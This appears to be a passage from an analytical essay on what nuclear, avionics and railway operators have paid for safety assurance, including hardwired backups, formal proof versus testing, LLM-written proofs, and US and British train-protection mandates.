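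The backup also created a lot of work. In 2011, HSE's *Design Information for Non-Computerised Safety System Required* recorded that EDF and AREVA had not yet supplied its detailed design. The regulator later accepted it as a Class 2 system, one level below the most important class. The backup still required paperwork even though it avoided software, because its hardwired platform must also be developed to nuclear safety standards, as EDF Energy's *I&C Tools, Development Process and Substantiation* explains.

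Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR (2024), reviewed its influence on the design after EDF's project company blamed British regulations for thousands of changes, including more steel and concrete. ONR describes the backup as a significant modification that took substantial design, testing and approval work and needed extra space and cooling. The project company says the protection system's cabinets doubled from 18 to 36, and lists an extra floor on two buildings among the consequences. ONR replies that changes to those buildings added less than 2% to the concrete in the main civil works. It gives no cost for the backup, and has an obvious interest in showing that its demands were proportionate.

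British law lets a company refuse a safety improvement if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit and the regulator agrees. ONR accepts that the changes took more effort than EDF and AREVA had estimated, but notes that the companies never argued this about the backup or any other modification. They may have thought the backup worth having, or they may equally have feared that reopening a settled design would cost more than building the backup. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 already had a hardwired backup, so they would have struggled to claim that the cost was unreasonable. At Flamanville 3 in France, where the design was further advanced, the solution was to duplicate some functions across the two existing systems.

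ONR also says that one benefit of a hardwired system has grown since it approved the design. The system can still shut the reactor down if an attacker compromises the computers, so the plant needs less cyber protection. If that saving is large, the original proposal undervalued diversity even from the owner's point of view.

The remaining software has needed extensive checking. CORYS's *Hinkley Point nearing a milestone in verification and validation of safety I&C* describes how a team of five to fourteen people spent three years checking the first version of the safety functions, which run on about 50 programmable controllers and have over 60,000 pages of documentation. That is 15 to 42 person-years for one contractor. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reports that the engineering firm Atkins will separately analyse the protection software with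 MALPAS, in the largest formal proof yet made with the tool.

### Limerick and the American fleet

American plants have been slower to change. In January 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) announced that it had amended the licences of the two reactors at Limerick, in Pennsylvania, so that Constellation could replace analogue safety controls with a digital system. World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project* calls it the first large-scale upgrade to a digital safety system at an operating US plant. Duke Energy's Oconee plant in South Carolina had installed digital reactor protection about fifteen years earlier, so Limerick's project is new in its scale, covering four safety-related systems.

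The project costs $167 million. Nuclear News reported in October 2021 that the Department of Energy would contribute $50 million, or about 30%. More than four years passed between the grant and the licence amendment, though design work must have taken some of that time.

Constellation (2026) says it is upgrading to improve reliability, fault diagnosis and resistance to cyberattack. Schumacher (2024) presents its business case in *Digital Infrastructure Modernization*. The case includes staff reductions, about 6,000 further hours of work saved each year, the rising price of materials for old equipment and the cost of keeping money tied up in spare parts. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 6,000 hours are worth $600,000 a year, so the project's other benefits must provide most of the justification.

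One of those is keeping the reactors running. Each of Limerick's units produces about 1,160 megawatts, or 27,800 megawatt-hours a day. At $50 per megawatt-hour (an invented but ordinary price), a unit loses about $1.4 million in sales for each day it is stopped. Half of the $167 million equals 60 days of lost sales. The units' licences run until 2044 and 2049, so the project could pay for itself by preventing three or four days of unplanned shutdown per unit each year. This estimate ignores the fuel that a stopped reactor saves and the interest on the investment, but it shows why an owner might pay a high price for new controls without caring about certification for its own sake.

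The licensing rules are also changing. The NRC says it is carrying out reforms required by recent executive orders and by the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up its work. One of those orders, issued in May 2025, required the agency to revise its regulations as a whole and issue final rules within 18 months, by November 2026. Limerick's application therefore went through largely under the old system, and its costs may be a poor guide to those of later projects.

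The reform could be more useful for judging demand than any past cost record, because it may show whether operators keep up their independent checks once approval becomes easier. Later applicants will be more informative, because plants already preparing applications will have paid for much of the evidence.

### Ordinary parts with nuclear paperwork

A nuclear plant also needs thousands of replacement parts, many identical to those sold to factories. Under US rules, a part with a safety function normally has to come from a supplier with a nuclear quality assurance programme. Many manufacturers have dropped theirs or never had one, because nuclear orders are small. The alternative is commercial-grade dedication, in which the plant or a specialist company buys an ordinary part and establishes reasonable assurance that it will perform its safety function.

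Engineers identify what the part has to do in an accident, then list the characteristics that matter, such as material, dimensions or response time. They can verify these through tests and inspections, a survey of the manufacturer's quality controls, supervision at the factory, or the part's performance record, and they normally combine several of these methods. After dedication, whoever did the work becomes legally responsible for reporting defects.

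A pump seal is fairly easy to dedicate because a laboratory can measure it. A digital controller is harder because no bench test can show that its software is free of rare errors. Engineers therefore have to examine how the manufacturer wrote and tested the program, and the manufacturer may have no reason to open its records for a handful of sales.

Plants seldom publish the price of a part with and without dedication, so the figures here are invented. Suppose an ordinary pressure sensor costs $2,000, the engineering file for dedicating it costs $60,000, and testing each one costs $1,000. If a plant orders ten, each costs $9,000, or 4.5 times the catalogue price. If a group of plants shares the file and orders 100, each costs $3,600, or 1.8 times the catalogue price. As with train radios, the size of the order affects the premium more than the degree of danger does.

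These parts nearly provide the price comparison that the rail and avionics markets lack, since the same sensor is sold with and without the evidence. But buyers can't choose the ordinary sensor when it has a safety function. A better test would be whether plants pay for dedicated parts in systems with no safety function, where ordinary parts are legal. If an owner did so regularly, that would suggest it was willing to pay for the evidence itself, though it might just want to stock one kind of spare.

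In Britain, EDF similarly adds its own independent software checks to the supplier's. According to MathWorks' *EDF Assesses Nuclear Plant Software Safety with Formal Methods Using Polyspace*, EDF's analysts typically use a tool that looks for defects in Class 2 software, and for Class 1 they add another that proves the absence of run-time errors such as division by zero. MathWorks, which sells both tools, says a recent project showed 0.07 defects per 1,000 lines.

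### Keeping the old equipment

Many plants have never replaced their analogue protection systems. RTO Insider's *NRC Approves 1st Digital Conversion of Nuclear Plant Safety Controls* (2026) describes the American fleet as largely analogue. Nuclear News' *NRC OKs I&C upgrade for Limerick* (2026) quotes a statement from the Commission that operators had used "existing regulatory flexibilities" to make targeted digital upgrades. US rules let an operator change a plant without prior approval if the change meets certain tests, including that it creates no new kind of malfunction. A shared software error is a new kind of malfunction, so operators have had a reason to prefer small upgrades that are easy to defend.

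The clearest account of why managers hold back from digital systems comes from the Darlington plant. Craigen and colleagues found that some managers at Ontario Hydro and AECL were delaying the replacement of hardware with computers because they feared costs they couldn't control. They could justify the changes on economic and technical grounds, but not for licensing. Craigen and colleagues also thought it clear that the two organisations would have abandoned the shutdown software if a hardwired system had been a practical alternative by then.

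The figures support the managers' view. Ontario Hydro expected to save C$1 million by computerising but spent C$4 million on verification, so the computers would have cost more than they saved even without a delay. With the two-month delay, the utility lost more than 40 times what it had hoped to save.

These operators can value safety and still keep an old analogue system. Such a system already has a licence and decades of operating experience, and its failures are usually easier to understand than those of software. Keeping it may therefore provide more assurance as well as cost less. The operators refuse to buy a digital system together with the evidence needed to license it because its advantages (easier maintenance, better displays, fewer manual tests) are worth less to them than the cost of the evidence and the risk of delay.

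Maintenance costs can change that decision. Lawford and Wassyng write that without formal verification, even a fairly minor change to shutdown software leads to another extensive and expensive round of testing and review. An owner therefore has more reason to pay for a well-verified design if it expects many changes, and can keep the old equipment if it expects none.

Analogue parts also wear out, and manufacturers stop making them. EDF has used its software checks to support replacements at existing British plants where the hardware-based instrument is no longer available. Limerick's owner also counted the rising cost of old parts in its business case. These operators pay for the evidence when they need a new system that the regulator won't accept without it. Their willingness to pay rises with the value of the plant's output and the difficulty of keeping old equipment in service. The cost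 records don't show any additional amount they would pay for assurance alone.

The subsidy for Limerick suggests that the benefits to its owner of going first may have been too small or too uncertain to justify the whole cost. But a subsidy can be sensible even if the owner would eventually have paid, since NRC presents the approval as a model for the rest of the fleet. Later applicants can study what NRC accepted and avoid some of the arguments that the first applicant had to pay to settle.

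## Whether the highest levels buy proof or documented process

Nuclear operators paid for whatever evidence the regulator would accept, and aircraft and railway suppliers do the same. At the highest levels, most of that evidence is traced requirements, reviews and test records. The standards accept mathematical proof for part of the work, but few companies use it. Perhaps the rest only want the certificate, which would make them poor customers for guaranteed-safe AI, or perhaps proof has cost too much and covered too little.

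### What a level A certificate rests on

*Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues) describes how Airbus traditionally verified level A software. Designers wrote requirements for every C function in informal pseudo-code. Testers read the pseudo-code, worked out test inputs and expected outputs by hand, and ran the function on the target hardware. Other engineers reviewed the tests, and reviewers also read the requirements, design and code at each stage. By 2018, verification accounted for about 70% of development costs.

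Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, distinguish process-based from product-based assurance. In process-based assurance, the authority accepts the software because the company successfully carried out the prescribed activities. In product-based assurance, confidence comes from showing that the program itself has the required properties. They say that DO-178B emphasised process mainly because the usual verification methods couldn't prove that a program was free of errors.

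Suppose a function must limit a pilot's pitch command to 25 degrees up or down. A tester might try 0, 24, 25, 26 and −180 degrees. To prove the function correct, an engineer writes a contract with a precondition, that the input is a valid number, and a postcondition, that the output stays within that range and equals the input whenever the input is within it. A proof tool then checks the code against the contract for every valid input. If the engineer forgets the second half of the postcondition, a function that always returns zero will pass.

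### Where the standards give credit for proof

DO-178B (1992) mentioned formal methods only briefly. Airbus obtained credit for proof on the A380 as an "alternative method", but according to the presentation *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), persuading the authorities was apparently "not a trivial matter". The industry then wrote DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, which RTCA, the American body that issues these standards, published in December 2011.

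DO-333 lets a company replace some tests with proof. Test coverage has no meaning for a proof, so the company must do four other things, which Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, explain:

- It verifies every requirement and justifies every assumption behind the proofs, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
- It shows that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, which would catch the missing half of the pitch contract.
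- It shows that no output depends on an input it shouldn't depend on.
- It looks for code that no requirement calls for, by review or by analysis other than formal analysis.

The company must also show that what it proved about the source code still holds for the compiled program. Some tests on the real hardware remain compulsory. Souyris and colleagues add that these software tests also expose hardware defects, which is useful because flight control computers are often new.

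Formal proof has a higher status in the standards for SIL 4, but is still optional. IEC 61508 only "highly recommends" it, and EN 50128 makes it even easier to avoid. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the combination of verification techniques that EN 50128 approves consists of testing, test coverage, tracing and one item from a short list. That list includes formal proof, but also static analysis and an analysis of the effects of software errors, so a railway supplier can reach SIL 4 without formal proof.

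### What companies paid for proof and what they gained

Airbus began using a proof tool in place of some unit tests in 2002. According to Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors include an Airbus engineer, this reduced the overall effort, even counting the additional checks on compiled code, mainly because the company could easily rerun the proofs when the software changed. The gain was limited because, as Brahmi and colleagues explain, designs were still informal and engineers spent a lot of time preparing inputs for the tools.

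Airbus then introduced a process in which designers write every detailed requirement as a contract, and software turns the contracts into inputs for proofs or tests. Airbus aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. In 2018, it had not reached that target and had no definite productivity measurements, but its engineers were confident of a 50% gain on two medium-sized projects.

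After two years, the teams had written 3,315 C functions and proved 98.5% of them, according to slides by Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues (2020), *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering process in avionics*. Engineers had to write a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop, for only 10% of the functions, and had to help finish a proof by hand for 2.3%. The unproved functions and 230 assembly-language routines had to be tested, so proof covered about 92% of all the routines. Airbus made the process mandatory for new avionics software it develops in-house and gave each of its roughly 60 developers 12 days of training, about 38 person-months in total. The slides don't include costs, and the presenters had developed the process.

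Dassault Aviation's use of proof was narrower. For the flight control software of its Falcon business jets, the company had to show that abnormal inputs couldn't break a few hundred assumptions in the code. Control engineers used to do this by hand, which took about a person-month for each release. Setting up the proof tools also took about a person-month, but later releases could mostly reuse the analysis, so the company saved about a person-month on each release after the first.

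The driverless Line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998, is the best-known railway example. Its developers used the B method, in which engineers write an abstract model of the software and refine it step by step into code, proving that each step preserves the model's properties. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who invented the method, reported in *Formal Methods: Theory Becoming Practice* (2007) that the safety-critical software had 86,000 lines of Ada and needed 27,800 proofs. Tools completed about 92% of the proofs automatically, and people finished the rest in 7.1 person-months. The developers did no unit tests on this code. Behm and colleagues (1999), who worked on the project, reported in *Météor: A Successful Application of B in a Large Project* that nobody had found a bug in the code after the proofs, either in testing or in service.

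The 7.1 person-months exclude writing the models, which must have taken far more work. The models also need a correct statement of what the trains should do, which the proofs can't provide.

CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, is an example of how the cost of one proof can be shared among many users. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and a faulty one can introduce errors into a correct program. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018), in *CompCert*, put the proof at 100,000 lines and six person-years. MTU, a German engine maker, adopted CompCert for the computers that control emergency diesel generators in nuclear power plants. Whenever someone found a bug in MTU's previous compiler, the company had to assess the effects and sometimes change its own code. After the supplier stopped supporting that version, MTU would have had to pay for bug checks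 or qualify a newer version.

AbsInt, which sells CompCert, says that MTU qualified it under IEC 60880 in 2017 and saved time and money, but gives no amounts. The reseller INDES quotes a user whose processor load fell by about 28%. A proved compiler can make critical software faster because its makers had often switched off their compilers' optimisations for fear of errors. CompCert's proof covers only the translation. A program that writes outside the bounds of an array can still crash, because the C language doesn't define what should happen then.

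The seL4 operating-system kernel is the usual example of a proof that took a lot of work. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports that designing and writing the kernel's 8,700 lines of C took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which nine went on reusable tools and libraries. Klein and colleagues expected another similar kernel to take eight person-years altogether. The proof uncovered 160 bugs in the C code, and testing and use by students had found only 16 of them.

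The table puts these projects beside Harpia's flight software and the Darlington inspection. A person-month is 152 hours, as in COCOMO II.

| Work | Lines of code | Effort | Hours per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpia, all work on level A software | 170,000 | 270,560 hours | 1.6 |
| Darlington, inspection only | 26,000, mostly comments | 35 person-years | 2.5 |
| seL4, code, proof and new tools | 8,700 | 22 person-years | 4.7 |
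| seL4, expected cost of a repeat | 8,700 | 8 person-years | 1.7 |
| Line 14, finishing proofs by hand only | 86,000 | 7.1 person-months | 0.01 |

At the $50 an hour used for Harpia, seL4 cost about $230 a line, compared with $80 for the flight software. Repeating the seL4 work would cost about as much per line as level A. The comparison makes seL4 look cheaper than it should, because Harpia's hours include hardware tests and records for the authority, which the kernel's developers didn't have to produce. Even so, proof doesn't look prohibitively expensive for a small program. It looks much worse for a large one, because the same rate would apply to hundreds of thousands of lines.

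### How widely companies use it

Nobody seems to have counted how many certified products rely on proof. *Formal Methods: Practice and Experience* (Woodcock and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 62 industrial projects. Respondents reported lower costs for about five times as many projects as higher costs, and better quality for 92% of all projects. But these projects had already chosen formal methods, and people who had a bad experience were probably less likely to reply, so the survey can't show how many companies use proof or whether it would save money elsewhere.

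The use of proof varies a lot by industry. Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, describes the users of program proof as "a few pioneers since the 1990s". B spread much further in metros, because Alstom and Siemens both used it for automatic train control and sold the systems around the world. Lecomte, Servat and Pouzancre (2007), in *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems*, describe its use for SIL 3 and SIL 4 controllers that open and close platform doors.

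The Paris operator RATP supported the development of the B method and its tools. It pushed its signalling suppliers towards proof, which buyers rarely do, and this is better evidence of demand for the guarantee itself than anything in the avionics record. The evidence is imperfect because RATP also needed state approval for a driverless metro.

### What SIL 4 equipment delivers in service

If certified equipment reliably met its target failure rate, a buyer would have little reason to pay for proof as well. In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, a paper for a 2019 conference of railway signal engineers, Short tried to measure whether SIL 4 equipment achieves its target of at most one unsafe failure in 100 million hours. He could find the number of installed units for only five kinds of equipment.

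| Equipment | Basis of the estimate | Hours in service |
|---|---|---|
| ETCS on-board units | 12,950 vehicles by 2018, cut to a third for idle time and orders not yet delivered | 300 million |
| SSI interlockings | 750 by 2007 | 150 million |
| Westrace interlockings | 1,200 by 2014 | 150 million |
| LockTrac L90 interlockings | about 400 by 2014, inferred from the number of signals | 60 million |
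| Elektra interlockings | 310 by 2016 | 50 million |
| Total | | 710 million |

Short knew of no accident that this equipment had caused, but he assumed that one had happened, which gives a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. But the standards limit unsafe failures, most of which don't lead to an accident. He estimated the ratio of unsafe failures to accidents from British trains that had passed a red signal, where about one potentially dangerous case in 500 ended in an accident. Allowing for a ratio of between 100 and 1,000, he put the unsafe failure rate of SIL 4 equipment at between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is the SIL 2 band.

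This result reflects the limits of the data and doesn't show that SIL 4 equipment is only as safe as SIL 2 requires. The calculation assumes one accident and hundreds of unsafe failures regardless of what happened, so a fleet that had never failed would have produced the same result. At 500 unsafe failures per accident, bringing the estimate down to 10⁻⁸ per hour would take 50 billion accident-free hours, 70 times as many as Short found. The assumed accident rate isn't especially cautious either. If the true rate were 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, there would still be a 37% chance of no accidents in 710 million hours. The usual 95% upper limit is three times as high.

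Direct evidence of failures is scarce. Short knew first-hand of two or three, one of them found before the equipment entered service. If three were the true total, the rate would be about 4 × 10⁻⁹, well within the SIL 4 band, but suppliers and railways rarely publish such failures and may not notice all of them. Short also showed that including other types of interlocking, trackside units and axle counters could bring the estimate down to about 10⁻⁸. On his assumptions, about 97% of the hours would then come from trackside units and axle counters. These are simpler than interlockings, so the rate for the more complicated equipment could be worse than the average.

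His data also don't separate proved software from tested software, so they can't show whether proof made any difference. Some of the interlockings are older than the European standards, which he says merely codified existing good practice. Suppliers were therefore already working with much of this rigour before the standards required it, which may be a sign of demand for it, although their customers were mostly national railways with their own safety rules.

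The aviation record is similar. Short cites a 1996 analysis of American data that found failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour for software that could contribute to a catastrophe. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that nobody had attributed a death to faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B appeared. They added that errors in aircraft in service tend to be in the requirements rather than the code.

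### Does choosing tests reveal a taste for certificates?

Choosing to test software instead of proving it may or may not show that a company wants the certificate more than the guarantee, depending on what proof would have cost and how many tests it would have replaced. Suppose that testing a set of functions costs $1 million and proving them costs $1.2 million. One company values the stronger guarantee at $500,000, and another doesn't value it at all. The last two rows show what happens if proof costs only $300,000.

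| Situation | Extra cost of proof | Company that values the guarantee | Company that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof costs $1.2 million and replaces no tests | $1.2 million | Tests only | Tests only |
| Proof costs $1.2 million and replaces the tests | $200,000 | Proof | Tests only |
| Proof costs $300,000 and replaces no tests | $300,000 | Proof and tests | Tests only |
| Proof costs $300,000 and replaces the tests | −$700,000 | Proof | Proof |

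The choice distinguishes the two companies only in the middle rows. Avionics before DO-333 was close to the first row, because a company that wanted a proof would normally have had to pay for the tests as well or persuade the authority to accept an exception. A decision to test in those years is therefore almost no evidence about demand.

The second row fits avionics since 2011 less well than it seems to, because the extra cost for many companies is much higher than in the example. They would have to train their staff, rewrite informal designs as contracts and qualify the tools. A supplier that expects only one release may never recover the money, as Dassault's figures show. NASA also expected companies to need more guidance than DO-333 provided, so in 2012 it commissioned *DO-333 Case Studies* from Boeing and Rockwell Collins.

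Proof has also covered too little to replace the rest of the evidence. Souyris and colleagues said there was no cost-effective way to prove that a whole avionics program met its requirements. Nearly a decade later, Brahmi and colleagues still found completely formal development impractical for most avionics software. If most of the remaining errors are in the requirements, a company that cares a great deal about safety might sensibly spend its next dollar reviewing the requirements rather than proving the code.

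Choosing proof doesn't show that a company values the guarantee, either. Airbus adopted proof mainly because hand-written tests were becoming unaffordable as its software grew, and MTU had a compiler problem to solve. Both may value the guarantee, but like the second company in the last row, they would have had reason to choose proof even if they didn't.

Proof that earns no certification credit would be a better sign of demand for proof. Souyris and colleagues wrote that Airbus had always introduced formal techniques that earned credit. Later, Brahmi and colleagues described using the analysis tool Astrée before certification to prove that control programs were free of run-time errors, and listed Astrée separately from the tools that earned credit. This suggests that Airbus wanted some of the proof for its own sake, though finding errors early also saves money on later tests.

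### How far AI has cut the cost of proof

Proof is an unusually good task for AI because a small, trusted program can check the result. A wrong proof fails the check, so the company doesn't have to trust the model that wrote it. The company still has to read the specification and check that the model hasn't added a convenient assumption.

Until recently, language models were poor at writing proofs about software. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) cites an earlier attempt with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which proved only 38% of the theorems in a verified file system. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested newer models on proofs about systems software written in Rust. With a customised set of prompts and steps, GPT-5 completed 56% of the tasks at an average of $0.52 each, or about $0.93 per successful proof. An engineer paid $50 an hour earns that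 in just over a minute. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 succeeded more often, but cost 2.4 times as much per task as the smaller Sonnet 4.5.

Prices depend heavily on the model. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a small open model trained on examples of such proofs. It solved 49% of the tasks at $0.61 each when it could correct its mistakes over five rounds. Sonnet 4.5 solved 46% at about $8 each without correction, and cost more than $30 each with it. *VERITAS* (2026) reports a cost of less than one cent per theorem on a benchmark of 244 theorems in the proof language Lean, but these theorems are much simpler than industrial software.

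These figures are for single proofs whose statement someone has already written. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), models had to fix real software issues and prove the fixes correct. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 used about 200,000 input tokens (the word fragments a model reads, which companies pay for) per issue without a proof. It used 438,000, or 2.2 times as many, when it also had to write the specification and the proof. Supplying the specification saved only 62,000 tokens. Judging by the tokens used per success, the model resolved about 85% of the issues in the full task. The 2.2 multiplier is similar to the two to three estimated for Harpia's level A software, but the baseline here costs very little, so doubling it adds little cost.

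Other results are less encouraging. The pilot study *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) gave six freely downloadable models 100 attempts each in Coq, the language of CompCert's proof. Some produced no valid proof, and DeepSeek's model produced one. This matters to suppliers that can't send confidential code to an outside service. *PROMISE* (2026) notes that large verification projects still take expert teams years, and describes current AI methods as "far from scaling" to them.

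The savings would also differ between companies. At Airbus, ordinary proof tools had already automated nearly all of the proofs, so cheaper proofs would save little there unless AI also wrote good contracts. Projects like seL4, where people wrote most of the proof by hand, have far more to gain. Even with cheaper proofs, companies would still need hardware tests, tool qualification and the authority's review.

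Most purchasing decisions in the cost records predate these tools. A supplier that decided against proof in 2010 would have paid roughly what seL4 cost, perhaps with no reduction in testing. Its decision shows only that it valued the guarantee at less than that price. It might well have paid a tenth as much, so the old choices can understate demand. Future choices could overstate it, because even a company that cares only about the certificate will choose proof where the authority accepts it in place of tests and AI makes it cheaper than testing.

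## Safety rules that buyers resisted or avoided

Proof was optional for the companies that chose tests instead, and they may have rejected it because of its price. Companies' reactions to new safety rules, and their ways of avoiding existing ones, are better evidence of demand. According to the floor argument, a company that already wanted the required rigour has no reason to avoid the rule, and little reason to oppose it unless the paperwork is expensive.

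### American railroads before the mandate

Positive train control (PTC) stops a train automatically before it can hit another train, take a curve too fast, enter a work zone or run through a switch left in the wrong position. Trackside equipment tells the train its speed limits and how far it may travel. If the engineer doesn't slow down in time, the on-board computer applies the brakes.

The United States had tried requiring such devices long before. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, updated in 2018, the Interstate Commerce Commission ordered 49 railroads in 1922 to install automatic train control on about 5,000 miles of track. In 1947 the Commission required such devices, or signals displayed in the cab, for trains running at 80 miles an hour or more. Many American passenger trains have since had a top speed of 79, as one would expect if railroads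 saw the devices mainly as a cost.

Railroads also gave up devices they already had. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), the rule implementing the PTC mandate, the older systems were expensive to maintain, and the Commission and the industry let many of them go as intercity passenger traffic declined after the Second World War. In this rare case of a relaxed requirement, the railroads behaved like companies that had installed the devices only to comply. But many of them were also struggling to survive, so they might have kept the equipment in better times.

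The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, asked for a study of automatic train control in 1970 and pressed for the technology for decades. Official reports in 1994, 1999 and 2004 found the safety benefits too small to justify the cost of a mandate. The Federal Railroad Administration tried to encourage adoption instead, committing about $40 million to prototypes and issuing a performance standard in 2005 that railroads could meet with any technology.

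Some railroads responded by developing PTC systems. In December 2006 the agency approved one built by BNSF, one of the largest freight companies, for 35 sections of its network. Amtrak, the national passenger operator, chose to develop another for its Michigan line, which entered service in 2001 and later allowed trains to run at 95 miles an hour. Still, the managers who allocated the railroads' capital considered a national system too expensive, and the companies planned to install PTC very slowly. The railroads therefore wanted some protection, but far less than Congress was about to require.

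### What the 2008 law cost

In January 2005 a freight train ran through a wrongly set switch at Graniteville, South Carolina, and released about 60 tons of chlorine. Nine people died. On 12 September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25. The president signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act 34 days later. It gave railroads until the end of 2015 to install positive train control (PTC) on main lines with regular passenger trains, and on the largest freight companies' busier lines if they carried gases that are poisonous to inhale.

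The Federal Railroad Administration estimated that positive train control (PTC) would cost $13.2 billion over 20 years at a 3% discount rate, or $9.5 billion at 7%. It put the safety benefits at $674 million and $440 million respectively, so each dollar of benefit would cost about $20. The agency acknowledged that the costs would far exceed the benefits, but said the law gave it no latitude to implement PTC differently.

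These figures imply a cost of about $285 million per life saved, after subtracting all the other safety benefits from the cost. The agency valued each prevented death at $6 million, so its total benefit from prevented deaths equals about 45 lives at the 3% discount rate, which counts a life saved in the future as less than one. An older official estimate of seven preventable deaths a year is higher than the agency assumed for the rule, but using it would still put the cost per life above $100 million.

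These figures leave out business benefits, whose size was disputed. The agency thought PTC might eventually help railroads save 5% of their fuel, worth $175 million a year. Over 20 years, discounted at 3%, that is about $2.6 billion, less than a third of the $8.4 billion the agency expected railroads to spend on maintenance. The Congressional Research Service expected little or no business benefit from the simpler systems that most railroads were installing. A study for the Chlorine Institute, reported by Progressive Railroading (2010), found that the rule "vastly understates" the benefits. Chlorine companies feared that the railroads would pass the cost on to them, so they had a reason to argue that the railroads would gain.

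The law also exempted freight lines that carried no passengers or toxic gas, so a railroad could avoid installing PTC on a line by rerouting the gas. Legislators estimated that releasing such lines would remove about 10,000 of the original 70,000 miles. At first the agency let railroads leave out these lines only after further analysis or if they met certain risk criteria. It dropped those conditions in 2012, according to GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2012), a review by the audit office of Congress. Rerouting takes the gas away from towns along the old line, so it isn't pure evasion, but it also suggests that railroads saw too little value in PTC to install it there voluntarily.

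By September 2015 no railroad had met the positive train control requirements, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Railroads, Shippers, Labor, and Retailers Agree that the Positive Train Control Deadline* (2015). Several railroads said they would or might suspend services at the end of the year if Congress didn't extend the deadline. The committee, which wanted an extension, pointed out that railroads had already spent over $5.5 billion and that the government had caused some of the delay. In 2013 the communications regulator stopped construction of radio poles for more than a year. The missed deadline is therefore weaker evidence of reluctance than the slow progress before 2008.

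In May 2015, while railroads were still installing PTC, an Amtrak train entered a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit, and eight passengers died in an accident that PTC would have prevented. Congress then extended the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had installed the equipment. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, that PTC was working on all 57,536 required miles.

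The Association of American Railroads' *America's Railroads Meet PTC Mandate, Look to the Future* (2020) reports that the seven largest freight railroads spent nearly $11.5 billion on PTC. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2018) cited an estimate of $3.5 billion for passenger railroads. Together, that is about $15 billion, or $260,000 per mile. The government provided $3.4 billion in grants and loans, mostly to passenger operators if the pattern of earlier years held. The agency's 2010 rule estimated the cost, excluding maintenance, at $4.8 billion, but the Congressional Research Service reports an earlier estimate of more than $10 billion, so it isn't clear how far costs overran.

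The railroads had planned to install PTC so slowly that most of the $15 billion counts as compliance spending. It would be useful to know whether they would keep PTC if Congress repealed the law, now that they have paid for the equipment. Commuter railroads would save some money by switching it off. GAO found that running and maintaining PTC took a median of about 4% of operating costs at 17 of them in 2022.

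### Automatic train protection in Britain

Britain considered a similar system at a much lower price and turned it down. In December 1988, a wiring fault near Clapham Junction made a signal show clear when it should have been red, and 35 people died in the resulting collision. The official inquiry recommended fitting automatic train protection (ATP) across the network after pilot schemes on two lines, and the government committed to this. ATP enforces signals, so it couldn't have prevented the Clapham crash, where the signal was wrong, but it would have prevented others.

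British Rail, the state-owned operator, estimated in 1994 that ATP would cost a net £759 million over 20 years, according to a ministerial answer (Hansard, 1996). In March 1995 the transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, told Parliament that the accidents ATP would prevent caused about 3% of deaths and injuries on the railway, excluding trespassers and suicides (Hansard, 1995). He accepted the advice of the Health and Safety Commission, the independent regulator, not to install ATP throughout the network. The Independent's *Railway safety plan scrapped* reported that ATP was expected to save around 50 lives over 30 years.

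StrategicRISK, a trade magazine, puts this at about £14 million per life, when the accepted figure was normally about £2 million for railways and about £700,000 for roads. David Maidment, who worked in British Rail's safety directorate, recalls in *'The Toss of a Coin', Chapter 13 / 1* that some recommendations after the 1987 fire at King's Cross underground station would have cost more than £100 million per life.

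The average covers a wide range. In a 1995 debate, the opposition politician Michael Meacher said that the busiest 30% of the network carried 80% of passenger miles (Hansard, 1995). If costs are proportional to network length and lives saved are proportional to passenger miles, the busiest part would cost £225 million and save 40 lives, and the rest would cost £525 million and save 10. The table uses these rough assumptions, which probably understate the cost of the busy lines because they have more signals and trains to equip.

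| Measure | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Normally acceptable for roads | £0.7 million |
| Normally acceptable for railways | £2 million |
| ATP on the busiest 30% of the network (calculated) | £5.6 million |
| ATP on the whole network | £14 million |
| ATP on the other 70% (calculated) | £52.5 million |
| Some recommendations after the King's Cross fire | Over £100 million |

The government had concluded that ATP might be justified on certain parts of the network, and it accepted ATP for all high-speed lines (Hansard, 1997). At £2 million per life, saving 50 lives was worth £100 million to the railway, less than a seventh of what the national system would have cost.

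Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems* says that the Great Western train protection pilot was nearly abandoned, and that the will and commitment to bring it into full use were lacking until a train passed a red signal at Southall in 1997 and seven people died. The company had already paid for much of the equipment, so the high cost of a national system can't explain why it made so little use of it.

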